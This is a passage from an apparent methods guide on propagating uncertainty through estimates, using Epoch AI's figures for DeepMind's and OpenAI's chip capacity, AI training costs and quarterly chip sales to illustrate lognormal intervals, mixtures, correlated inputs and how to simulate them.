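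Epoch AI obtained a median of 1.58 million H100e and a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million from thousands of such draws. If the inputs are right, the stacked range of 0.64 to 3.9 million would contain the true number about 99.8% of the time.

You can get nearly the same interval with a pocket calculator. Each factor has a log half-width, h = ½ × ln(high ÷ low). The combined half-width is the square root of the sum of their squares, as with the log spreads in the B200 price.

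| Factor | Low | Median | High | h | h² | Part of total h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned fleet | 4.25M | 4.98M | 5.85M | 0.160 | 0.026 | 12% |
| Operational share | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.235 | 0.055 | 25% |
| DeepMind's share | 32% | 46% | 67% | 0.369 | 0.137 | 63% |

- The medians multiply to 4.98M × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58M.
- The squares add up to 0.217, and the square root is 0.466.
- The ends lie a factor of e^0.466 ≈ 1.594 from the median, at 0.99 million and 2.52 million.

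Each end is within about 2% of the simulated one. The two differ because the factors are not exactly lognormal and Epoch AI rounds its published figures.

The interval for the owned fleet is also easy to calculate by hand. The fleet is a sum, so the half-widths are in chips instead of logarithms, with 0.32 million for Nvidia chips and 0.74 million for TPUs. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.80 million, which matches the published interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. The interval for DeepMind's share is harder to calculate, partly because Epoch AI drew the share's two uncertain parts with a correlation of 0.5. The interval in the table therefore comes from the simulation.

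The hand calculation is a good way to check code. If their results differ by much more than they do here, either the code has an error or something in the model, such as a correlation or a very skewed input, needs explaining.

With a distribution, we can also calculate probabilities, which a range alone doesn't allow. If we treat the result as lognormal, the probability that DeepMind had more than 2 million H100e is about 20%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and described its lead over DeepMind as narrow and uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that OpenAI had more computing capacity than DeepMind is roughly 60%.

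### Software and the number of draws

Epoch AI does its simulations in Python, but simpler tools exist. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet whose cells hold distributions, and Squiggle is a small programming language for the same purpose. In Squiggle, the whole DeepMind estimate takes five lines, with chips in millions of H100e:

```
fleet = (0.955 to 1.59) + (3.08 to 4.54)
operational = 0.55 to 0.87
cloud = 0.45 to 0.55
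share = cloud * (0.2 to 0.6) + (1 - cloud) * (0.4 to 0.8)
fleet * operational * share
```

According to the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, the word "to" creates a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers. *Squigglepy* offers similar functions in Python. A user who types "2 to 10" has therefore chosen a shape and a confidence level without having to think about either. These five lines leave out the correlation between DeepMind's two parts, so they give a slightly narrower interval, about 1.05 to 2.4 million by hand calculation.

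Random sampling adds a little error. Each end of the DeepMind interval has a standard error of about 0.6% with 10,000 draws and about 6% with 100. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about DeepMind's share, so a million draws would make the answer more repeatable but hardly more accurate.

### The input that matters most

DeepMind's share accounts for 63% of the total h², so better information about it would narrow the result most. If Google disclosed that share and it was exactly 46%, the 90% interval for DeepMind's chips would shrink to about 1.19 to 2.10 million. Knowing the exact size of Google's owned fleet would barely help, narrowing the interval only to about 1.02 to 2.45 million.

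Another common test moves one input at a time across its 90% interval while the others stay at their medians:

| Input moved | Result, H100e | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Operational share | 1.25M–2.01M | 0.75M |
| DeepMind's part of cloud | 1.32M–2.02M | 0.70M |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | 1.28M–1.98M | 0.70M |
| TPUs owned | 1.36M–1.83M | 0.47M |
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.49M–1.69M | 0.20M |
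| Cloud share | 1.54M–1.61M | 0.08M |

The operational share comes first in this table because the table splits DeepMind's share into three inputs, which the previous table did not. DeepMind's share as a whole contributes much more. An analyst deciding where to do more research should group inputs that a single piece of evidence could settle. For example, a disclosure from Google about DeepMind's allocation would settle both of DeepMind's parts.

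The cloud share has almost no effect. Google's statement about it was still useful because it let Epoch AI reason about the two halves separately, but finding out whether the split was 48% or 52% would be a waste of time.

### Choosing a distribution

Lognormal distributions suit prices and chip counts, which people could misjudge by some factor in either direction. Normal distributions suit errors that add, such as those in a total of many small items. The choice hardly matters for narrow ranges: if the high end is 1.5 times the low end, the median of a normal is only 2% above that of a lognormal with the same interval. If the high end is ten times the low end, the normal's median is 74% higher, and the normal also gives some probability to negative values.

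Epoch AI tested this in January 2026, when it switched the price distributions in its chip sales models to lognormals, from a uniform distribution for AMD's chips and a normal one for TPUs. It reported only a minor effect on its medians and intervals. Chip prices have fairly narrow ranges, so the result is weak evidence about inputs that span a factor of ten or more.

A uniform distribution makes every value between two limits equally likely and rules out everything beyond them. It suits an input that has real limits when there is no reason to favour the middle. Analysts often misuse it by entering the ends of a 90% interval as the limits, which reduces the chance of a value outside the interval from 10% to zero.

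A triangular distribution also has fixed limits, but its probability peaks at one value and falls in a straight line on both sides. Epoch AI uses one to model rounding error. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts (GW), so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. Epoch AI put the peak at zero error because it considered the extremes less likely. The resulting 90% interval is ±34 MW.

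Rounding alone gives no reason to expect the true value near the middle, so a uniform distribution with an interval of ±45 MW would be easier to defend. The change is trivial for OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but it raises the error from 17% to 22% for the 0.2 GW that OpenAI reported at the end of 2023.

Shares need more care because they can't exceed 100%. For DeepMind's share of internal use, Epoch AI specified a lognormal with a 90% interval of 40% to 80%, which puts about 0.3% of draws above 100%. For the share of Meta's chips that its AI laboratory used in 2025, Epoch AI clipped the distribution, replacing draws below 10% with 10% and draws above 90% with 90%. Clipping removes impossible values without changing the shape of the distribution between the limits.

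A more natural choice for a share is a distribution that stays between 0 and 1 by construction. One option is the beta distribution. Another is to work with the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which have no upper limit, and give their logarithm a bell curve. The choice affects more than the rare extremes:

| 90% interval for the share | Median, lognormal | Median, bell curve on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's part of cloud, 20%–60% | 35% | 38% |
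| DeepMind's part of internal use, 40%–80% | 57% | 62% |
| DeepMind's share overall | 46% | 50% |

Changing only to the log-odds version raises DeepMind's median from 1.58 to about 1.72 million H100e and nearly eliminates OpenAI's lead over it. The higher share is also closer to Epoch AI's written description of DeepMind's share as "around half" of Google's AI computing. Neither shape is inherently correct, but an analyst can avoid leaving the choice to the software by writing down a median along with the two ends of the range, then picking a distribution that fits all three.

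### A mixture for doubt about a definition

None of these shapes alone can represent the uncertainty in OpenAI's disclosure. The company said it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, but did not make clear whether this was IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or gross power, which also includes cooling and the building's other needs. In Epoch AI's model, gross power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power.

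Epoch AI considers IT power much more likely. The technology industry usually quotes it, and the other reading would give OpenAI just over 1 million H100e, which seemed surprisingly low. The model therefore uses a mixture, a distribution that combines two or more others in fixed proportions:

- In 90% of draws, the disclosed figure is IT power, and the model multiplies it by a number close to 1 (90% interval 0.95 to 1.05).
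- In the other 10%, the figure is gross power, and the model divides it by a number between about 1.1 and 1.7.

A single wide distribution would be wrong here because it would make values between the two readings the most likely. A weighted average of the readings would also be wrong because it would lower the power by about 3%, which isn't the right correction under either reading.

After adjusting for rounding and possible error in OpenAI's figure, the model gives a median of 1,950 MW of IT power. Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI added each generation of Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, allowing for a delay before installation. An H100 takes 1,275 watts of server power and a GB200 takes 1,833, plus about 14% for other equipment. The result is 1.74 million H100e, with an interval from 72% to 126% of the median. The interval extends further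 below the median than above it largely because OpenAI's figure may refer to gross power.

The weight on the unlikely reading strongly affects the low end of a 90% interval. Epoch AI gave gross power a weight of 10%, and half of the gross-power draws reduce the figure to below 0.73 of its face value. Those draws make up 5% of the total, so the 5th percentile of the adjustment is 0.73. With a weight of 4%, the 5th percentile would have been about 0.93, and a reader could hardly tell from the interval that there was another reading. A report that uses a mixture should therefore give the weight and the result under each reading as well as the combined interval.

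Mixtures also suit events that may not have happened. Epoch AI gave a 25% chance that, by the end of 2025, Meta was not yet using any of the cloud capacity it had agreed to rent, and otherwise drew Meta's yearly spending on that capacity from $0.5 to $3.5 billion. For SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, it gave a 33% chance that part of a second group of chips at one site was already running. SpaceXAI's median is 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The interval extends about three times as far above the median as below it, so a symmetrical "plus or minus" would misdescribe it.

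### A second route to the same number

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converted these yearly totals to a rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the hourly price of renting chips.

| OpenAI's capacity, H100e | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) |
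|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74M (1.24M–2.17M) | 1.64M (1.14M–2.41M) |

The close match between the power-based and spending-based medians for 2025 is good evidence, because power and spending data are largely separate sources with different possible errors. If the 1.9 GW had been gross power, the spending-based median would have been well above the power-based one.

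For 2024, the spending-based figure is 32% higher than the power-based one. This gap is weak evidence of a conflict, because if the two errors are independent and the stated intervals are right, a gap at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. Epoch AI kept the power-based result for both years because OpenAI had disclosed its power directly, while the spending method needs more assumptions to turn a yearly total into capacity on one day. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates, with more weight on the narrower one, would instead give about 410,000 for 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 320,000 to 530,000.

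The choice between power and spending estimates matters more for growth than for either year alone. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025 according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. Extrapolating these growth rates for two more years would make the forecasts differ by a further factor of two.

### Ranges that are not intervals

The procedure depends on knowing what the input ranges mean, and some published ranges look like 90% intervals but aren't. One widely cited example is Epoch AI's finding, using data up to February 2025, that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model had fallen 9 to 900 times per year.

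To get those numbers, Epoch AI took six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and several performance levels on each. For each level, it listed the cheapest model that reached it at each point in time and fitted a trend to the prices. Across the 21 resulting trends, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for instance, fell 40-fold per year.

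The range from 9 to 900 therefore describes how the rate of decline varies between tasks and levels. It does not mean that a single rate has a 90% chance of lying between those limits. Adding benchmarks could only widen a range from slowest to fastest, whereas more data would usually narrow an interval for the typical rate.

Epoch AI labels the difference correctly in its list of key findings. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold per year, with a "90% CI" of 4 to 6, while prices have fallen between 9- and 900-fold "depending on the milestone". *The Price of Progress* (2025) kept that qualification when it cited the result. Someone who dropped it and typed "9 to 900" into Squiggle would get a lognormal with a median of 90 and a mean of about 240, but the actual median is 50.

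The right input depends on what is being forecast. For the cost of a particular task, an analyst should use the trend for the most similar benchmark and performance level, then add uncertainty about whether it will continue. That uncertainty is considerable, since the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold per year when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards. The trend also depends on how cost is measured. *The Price of Progress* also cites a study in which the cost of obtaining a correct answer fell only 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

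### Does breaking an estimate into parts improve it?

Dividing an estimate into inputs makes it easier to inspect but doesn't guarantee a better answer. Psychologists have tested whether it helps by asking some people for a quantity directly and others for its parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon suggested in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975) that people may do better if they supply the data and leave the calculation to a computer.

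MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when estimating a quantity from its parts works. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate either whole quantities or their parts, which the researchers then combined using formulas. The participants made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if that is larger, so 1 is perfect and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten.

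| Problem | True value | Error ratio, whole | Error ratio, parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
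| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Estimating the parts was more accurate than estimating the whole for five of the six large quantities but only one of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain for large quantities as roughly 20-fold. They got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other, so a drop from 17.4 to 10.0 counts as an improvement of 7.4. Dividing the ratios is a fairer measure of a multiplicative error, and it gives a median improvement of about 4-fold. The gain ranges from 50-fold for car accidents to slightly negative for TV Guide.

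Breaking the problem into parts didn't help with the question about Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. One part was the US population, which participants typically misjudged by a factor of two. In a real estimate, the analyst would look it up. In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) gave their participants the population figure, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, and those participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

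Decomposition did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated whole quantities expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. Those who estimated parts expected 32.6% to be that close, and 9.0% were. Decomposition prevented some enormous errors, but it did not produce more answers that were nearly right.

Later evidence is favourable but limited. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from the students' judgements about related events were more accurate than their direct estimates, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found surprisingly few controlled comparisons. Two favoured separate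 estimates for components of a time series, such as trend and seasonal variation. The review also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when answering so many questions tires people.

Some analysts now ask language models for inputs. The spread of repeated answers does not work as an interval, because the answers tend to share the same error. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 estimation problems from 15 small and medium-sized open models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and right on average for each problem.

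A model makes much the same error every time it answers a given question, and averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. Discussion between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Using different models helped only modestly, because they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may make smaller errors, but a narrow spread of repeated answers would not be evidence that they do.

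Decomposition should help in estimating DeepMind's computing capacity, because the capacity is large and uncertain, and some components of the estimate, such as Google's total fleet, are better known than the capacity itself. The experiments also support stopping when the components become harder to judge than the total. Google had not said how it divided its computing between cloud and internal uses at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI did not estimate DeepMind's share of each. It used a single overall share of 25% to 75%, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess", and estimated that DeepMind had 420,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

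## Inputs that rise and fall together: training costs

In the B200 price calculation and most of the DeepMind estimate, the inputs were treated as independent. Real inputs are often linked, and the links can affect how wide the range of results is as much as the input ranges do. Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two inputs tend to be high or low together. It ranges from −1, where one input is always high when the other is low, to 1, where they always rise and fall together. At 0, they have no tendency to move in the same direction or in opposite directions.

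### The formula with correlation

For a product of lognormal inputs, the log spread of the result follows from

σ² = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The first sum covers every input and the second covers every pair of inputs, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of inputs i and j. If all the correlations are 0, the second sum disappears and only the squares remain, as in the earlier calculations. If they are all 1, the right-hand side equals (Σσᵢ)², so the spreads themselves add up, as they do in a stacked range.

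Correlation between inputs has the opposite effect when one is divided by the other. If a high price tends to come with a high value in the denominator, the two partly cancel and the result becomes more certain.

Take the earlier example of five inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of three either way, and give every pair the same correlation. The log spread of the product is then √(5 + 20ρ) times that of one input:

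| Correlation between every pair | Calculation | 90% interval, either side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3^√5 | 12-fold |
| 0.1 | 3^√7 | 18-fold |
| 0.5 | 3^√15 | 70-fold |
| 1 | 3⁵ | 243-fold |

Even a correlation of 0.1 has a visible effect, because five inputs form ten pairs. Negative correlations narrow the result. But the number of inputs that can move against one another is limited, because two inputs that both move against a third tend to move together. If all five inputs are equally correlated, the lowest possible correlation is −0.25.

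### One training run, four answers

Consider an invented training run with these 90% ranges: 50,000 to 100,000 chips, 60 to 120 days, and $1.50 to $2.50 per chip-hour.

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The medians are about 70,700 chips, 85 days and $1.94, which give a cost of $279 million. The log half-widths, calculated as for DeepMind, are 0.347 for chips, 0.347 for days and 0.255 for the price. Their squares add up to 0.305, and the square root of that sum is 0.553. If the inputs are independent, the ends of the interval are therefore a factor of e^0.553, or 1.74, from the median.

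A correlation of 0.5 between chips and days adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.347 × 0.347 = 0.120 to the sum of squares, which raises the factor to 1.92. A correlation of −0.5 subtracts the same amount, which lowers the factor to 1.54.

| Assumption | 90% interval for the cost | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs move together (the stacked range) | $108M–$720M | 6.7 |
| Chips and days correlated at +0.5 | $145M–$535M | 3.7 |
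| All independent | $160M–$485M | 3.0 |
| Chips and days correlated at −0.5 | $181M–$429M | 2.4 |

Analysts can reasonably choose different signs for the correlation between the number of chips and the length of a training run. Someone who knows only that a company is training a new flagship model should expect a positive correlation, because ambitious projects tend to use more chips and run for longer. Someone who also has a rough figure for the total compute should use a negative one, because more chips would then mean fewer days. Since the correlation depends on what the analyst knows as well as how training works, new evidence can change its sign even if the three ranges stay the same.

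### Where correlation comes from

Estimates often share a source. Epoch AI relied partly on SemiAnalysis for its H100 prices in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If SemiAnalysis misjudged the discounts that large buyers receive, all three years' prices could be wrong in the same direction.

Inputs can also share a cause. For example, a rush to train models would increase both the number of chips per run and the price of renting them. In early 2025, overheating server racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months after delivery. Epoch AI cites this as an industry-wide delay that typical installation times do not capture. Such a delay lowers the share of chips in operation at several companies at once, so an analyst who adds up their fleets shouldn't assume that the errors in the individual estimates will cancel out.

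When a total is known, errors in estimates of its parts tend to move in opposite directions. Nvidia, for example, reports its revenue from AI computing but does not consistently break it down by chip. If an analyst assigns too much of that revenue to one generation of chips, too little is left for the others.

The hardest correlation to notice arises when the same analysts estimate several inputs, because it doesn't show up in the data. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's AI laboratory had a 33% to 80% share of Meta's computing and called the range "pretty rough". Its range for DeepMind also rested on guesswork. If Epoch AI's analysts overestimate how much large technology companies favour frontier AI over advertising, both shares will be too high.

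### What published estimates assume

Published training costs are much less certain than the invented one. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that training GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Both models date from 2023. The researchers spread the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking over the hardware's useful life, assigned the training run its share, and added the cost of electricity.

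Cottier and colleagues judged such estimates accurate only within a factor of three to four, at 90% confidence, for models trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. For models trained on Google's TPUs, the factor was five. GPT-4's cost could therefore have been anywhere from roughly $10 million to $160 million, and Gemini Ultra's from $6 million to $150 million, so these figures don't show which model cost more.

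The growth rate of training costs is better known than their level. Costs have grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Cottier and colleagues attribute this to well-understood trends in compute. Errors shared by all the models also cancel out of the growth rate. When the team used cloud rental prices instead of purchase prices, costs roughly doubled on average, but growth changed only to 2.6-fold per year. Errors confined to some models don't cancel this way. Leaving out the models that ran on TPUs, whose prices the team had to estimate, raised the growth rate to 2.9-fold per year, although this also changed the sample.

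Staff costs raise the opposite problem, because errors can cancel too easily. For most of the models whose staff costs they estimated, Cottier and colleagues gave each contributor a workload between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. If a simulation of a project with 300 contributors draws each person's workload separately, the average is certain to within about 10%. If it draws one workload for everybody, the average is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction. Workloads differ between people, and the typical workload is also unknown, so a good simulation needs one shared draw for the typical workload and separate draws for the differences.

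A more recent estimate makes its assumption about dependence explicit. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had published their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They calculated the cost of each final training run as

cost = operations ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

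Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu put it at 15% to 35% for most training, and the price of a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00, both as 10th to 90th percentile ranges. In each of 50,000 draws, they used the same utilisation and the same price for all the models, because they thought both depended largely on the market or the period.

This choice keeps the total uncertain. For one model whose number of operations is known, the formula uses the two ranges to give a 90% interval of a factor of 2.0 either way. If utilisation and price varied independently across ten equally expensive models, the interval for their total would be a factor of only about 1.26 either way. Denain and Wu's total for MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo video models, is 12.2% of research computing spending, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a factor of 1.9 either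 way, so adding up several models removed almost none of the uncertainty.

Assuming the same utilisation for every model is probably too strict, since model designs and the skill of engineering teams vary. Assuming the same price is easier to defend for companies that rent similar chips in the same year.

The most uncertain cost estimate was for MiniMax's Hailuo 02, with a median of $18 million and a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Uncertainty about utilisation and price accounts for only part of that width. If the cost is roughly lognormal, the number of operations must also be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

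Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The range is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the main-text range, so using it instead would roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage. If the chosen range is wrong, the same error would affect the estimates for both models and both companies.

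Shared inputs also affect comparisons between companies. Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A different rental price would change both figures by the same proportion, so the gap between them is more certain than it appears from their overlapping intervals. The gap depends mainly on MiniMax's Hailuo models. Without them, MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's research spending from the denominator.

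The largest American developers spend far more. Denain and Wu cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of released models, out of $5 billion for research computing. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026. The cost of the most expensive run had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The tenfold growth is probably more reliable than the dollar figure, since an error in method that changes both cost estimates by the same factor doesn't affect their ratio.

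### Errors shared across quarters

The same reasoning applies to sums, where correlation decides whether adding more items reduces the relative error. If n equal items each have a relative error e, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the relative error of the total is

e × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

If chip sales are equal in each of twelve quarters and each quarter's figure is uncertain by 30%, the total is uncertain by about 9% when the errors are independent, 22% when their correlation is 0.5, and 30% when they are fully shared. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more quarters would not help much, because the uncertainty of the total cannot fall below 30% × √0.5, or about 21%.

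Chip sales vary from quarter to quarter, so errors cancel out even less. Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity sold has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, the latest quarter makes up over 25% of a three-year total, and even independent errors of 30% in each quarter's figure leave the total uncertain by 12%. Growth can also come in jumps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its shipments of TPU computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026.

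Nvidia's sales show how much the assumption matters for a real stock of chips. When it divides Nvidia's revenue by price, Epoch AI uses one H100 price range for all the quarters of a year. The price range accounts for about 60% of the squared width of a typical quarter's interval, and the rest comes mostly from how Epoch AI divides the revenue between chips. If the same price error runs through every quarter and the other errors are independent, the correlation between quarters is about 0.6. The Epoch AI table of quarterly sales then gives these totals:

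| Chips sold up to October 2025 | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Epoch AI's medians | 4.31M | 2.54M |
| 90% interval, all errors independent | 4.06M–4.55M | 2.38M–2.70M |
| 90% interval, price error shared | 3.72M–4.89M | 2.21M–2.87M |
| 90% interval, all errors shared | 3.64M–5.09M | 2.17M–2.97M |
| Nvidia's figure, outside China | 4M | 3M |

Blackwell is the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia's chief executive put Blackwell sales at 6 million, but that counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so Nvidia sold 3 million chips. If the 6 million was rounded up from 5.5 million, Nvidia still sold 2.75 million chips, which is above the interval for independent errors but within both of the others. Epoch AI's possible explanations also point to shared errors. Its Blackwell prices may be too high in general, or cheaper versions of the chip may make up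 more of the sales than it assumed.

The Hopper figure is a weaker test because Epoch AI had already seen Nvidia's number. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had inflated its Hopper prices, found that its count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate.

The two generations together total 6.84 million chips, within about 2% of Nvidia's figure of 7 million. The Hopper count is too high and the Blackwell count too low, which would be expected if Epoch AI had assigned too much of a known revenue total to Hopper. These negatively correlated errors offset each other in the combined number of chips, but less fully in computing capacity, because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e.

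The estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chips are the clearest case of an error shared by every quarter. In January 2026, the Epoch AI table listed 425,000 chips for each of the first two quarters of 2025 and 575,000 for each of the last two. After Amazon disclosed its total, Epoch AI revised the figures to 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000. Each quarter's estimate fell by between 41% and 51%, because all four had depended on the same inference from Amazon's data centres.

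Similarly, when Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's profit margins and how quickly Google moves to new TPU generations, its estimate of total TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5%. Most of the change came from assuming a more powerful mix of chips, which affected many quarters at once.

Silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, provide a smaller example. Epoch AI estimated how many advanced wafers the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped by dividing its revenue by a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. Its estimates for the four quarters of 2025 were 13%, 6%, 11% and 4% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Because these differences were all in the same direction, they did not cancel out, and the yearly total was 8% higher, about the same as the average quarterly gap. A price of about $21,600, which is within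 Epoch AI's own range, would remove the difference in the total.

Timing errors do mostly cancel over a year. Manufacturers use wafers and memory weeks before the finished chip is sold, so Epoch AI has to assume a delay when it assigns components to quarters. If the assumed delay is wrong, some components move into a neighboring quarter, but most of the year's total stays the same. Epoch AI therefore has good reason to trust its annual component estimates more than its quarterly ones. Adding up the quarters does not remove errors in the underlying chip counts, however, because those errors affect every quarter.

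### Three ways to put dependence into a simulation

The most informative method is to model the common cause. In the training-run example, a project's ambition could affect both the number of chips and the number of days:

1. Draw one "ambition" factor with a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.78 to 1.28.
2. Draw two more factors of the same width, one for chips and one for days.
3. Multiply the median number of chips by the ambition factor and the factor for chips.
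4. Multiply the median number of days by the same ambition factor and the factor for days.

If the ambition factor is 1.2 and the separate factors are 0.9 and 1.1, the run uses about 76,400 chips for 112 days. Over many draws, chips and days keep their original 90% ranges. Ambition accounts for half of the variance of each logarithm, so the correlation between the logarithms is 0.5. Critics can debate whether ambition matters that much more easily than they can debate a correlation coefficient given without explanation. The same factor can also affect the rental price if demand from large projects pushes prices up.

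Conditional ranges work well when an expert can judge one input better after hearing the value of another:

1. Choose the input to draw first, such as the number of chips.
2. Ask for a range of days if the run used 50,000 chips, and another if it used 100,000.
3. In each draw, pick the number of chips, then find the matching range of days by interpolating between the two answers.
4. Draw the number of days from that range.
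5. Check that the days from all the draws together still have a believable range.

For a correlation of −0.5, the answers would be 75 to 136 days with 50,000 chips and 53 to 96 days with 100,000. An engineer can probably judge those ranges more easily than a correlation. If the total compute is well known, using it in the formula instead of chips and days is simpler still. Denain and Wu did this by starting from the number of operations.

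Rank correlation is useful when the analyst can say only that two inputs tend to move together. It compares the order of the values instead of their size. Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a widely used method in 1982:

1. Draw all the values of each input separately, from whatever distribution suits it.
2. Create a column of bell-curve scores for each input and shuffle each column at random.
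3. Combine the columns mathematically so that they have the desired correlations.
4. Rearrange each input's values so that their order matches the order of its column. The largest value goes in the row with the highest score, the next largest in the row with the next highest, and so on.
5. Calculate the result row by row.

A sample of five draws shows what the rearrangement does:

| Chips | Days, in order | Days, rearranged |
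|---|---|---|
| 52,000 | 63 | 85 |
| 61,000 | 74 | 74 |
| 70,000 | 85 | 63 |
| 83,000 | 98 | 115 |
| 97,000 | 115 | 98 |

The last two columns contain the same five values. Their rank correlation with the chip values is 1 when they are in order and 0.5 after the rearrangement. The method doesn't change any input's distribution, so it works with uniform, triangular or clipped inputs as well as lognormals.

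A single correlation coefficient treats the link between inputs as the same in every year. The number of chips and their prices might be almost unrelated in ordinary years but rise together in a boom, so modelling the boom itself would be better. If nobody can defend a particular correlation, an analyst can instead calculate limits on the result that hold for any correlation.

### Epoch AI's choices

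Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 in two places in its estimates of developers' computing capacity. In a third place it assumes independence, although a link seems plausible. The table shows how much each choice matters.

| Quantity | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | Epoch AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing | 34%–63% | 32%–67% | 30%–70% | 0.5 |
| Error in Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2024, from the yearly totals | 14% | 17% | 20% | 0.5 |
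| Error in Google's owned fleet, H100e | 0.80M | 0.94M | 1.06M | Independent |

Strong demand for DeepMind's models would raise its share of both Google Cloud's chips and the internal ones, which supports assuming a positive correlation. The value of 0.5 is a judgement, but it produces an interval that matches Epoch AI's separate statement that DeepMind's share could plausibly be between one-third and two-thirds. Checking a correlation against a direct judgement of the combined quantity is a sensible test if the analyst makes that judgement before seeing the simulation.

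For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, as reported by the news site The Information, and allowed for an error of 20% either way in each figure. If one figure includes costs other than computing, the other probably does too, so a positive correlation between the two errors makes sense here too.

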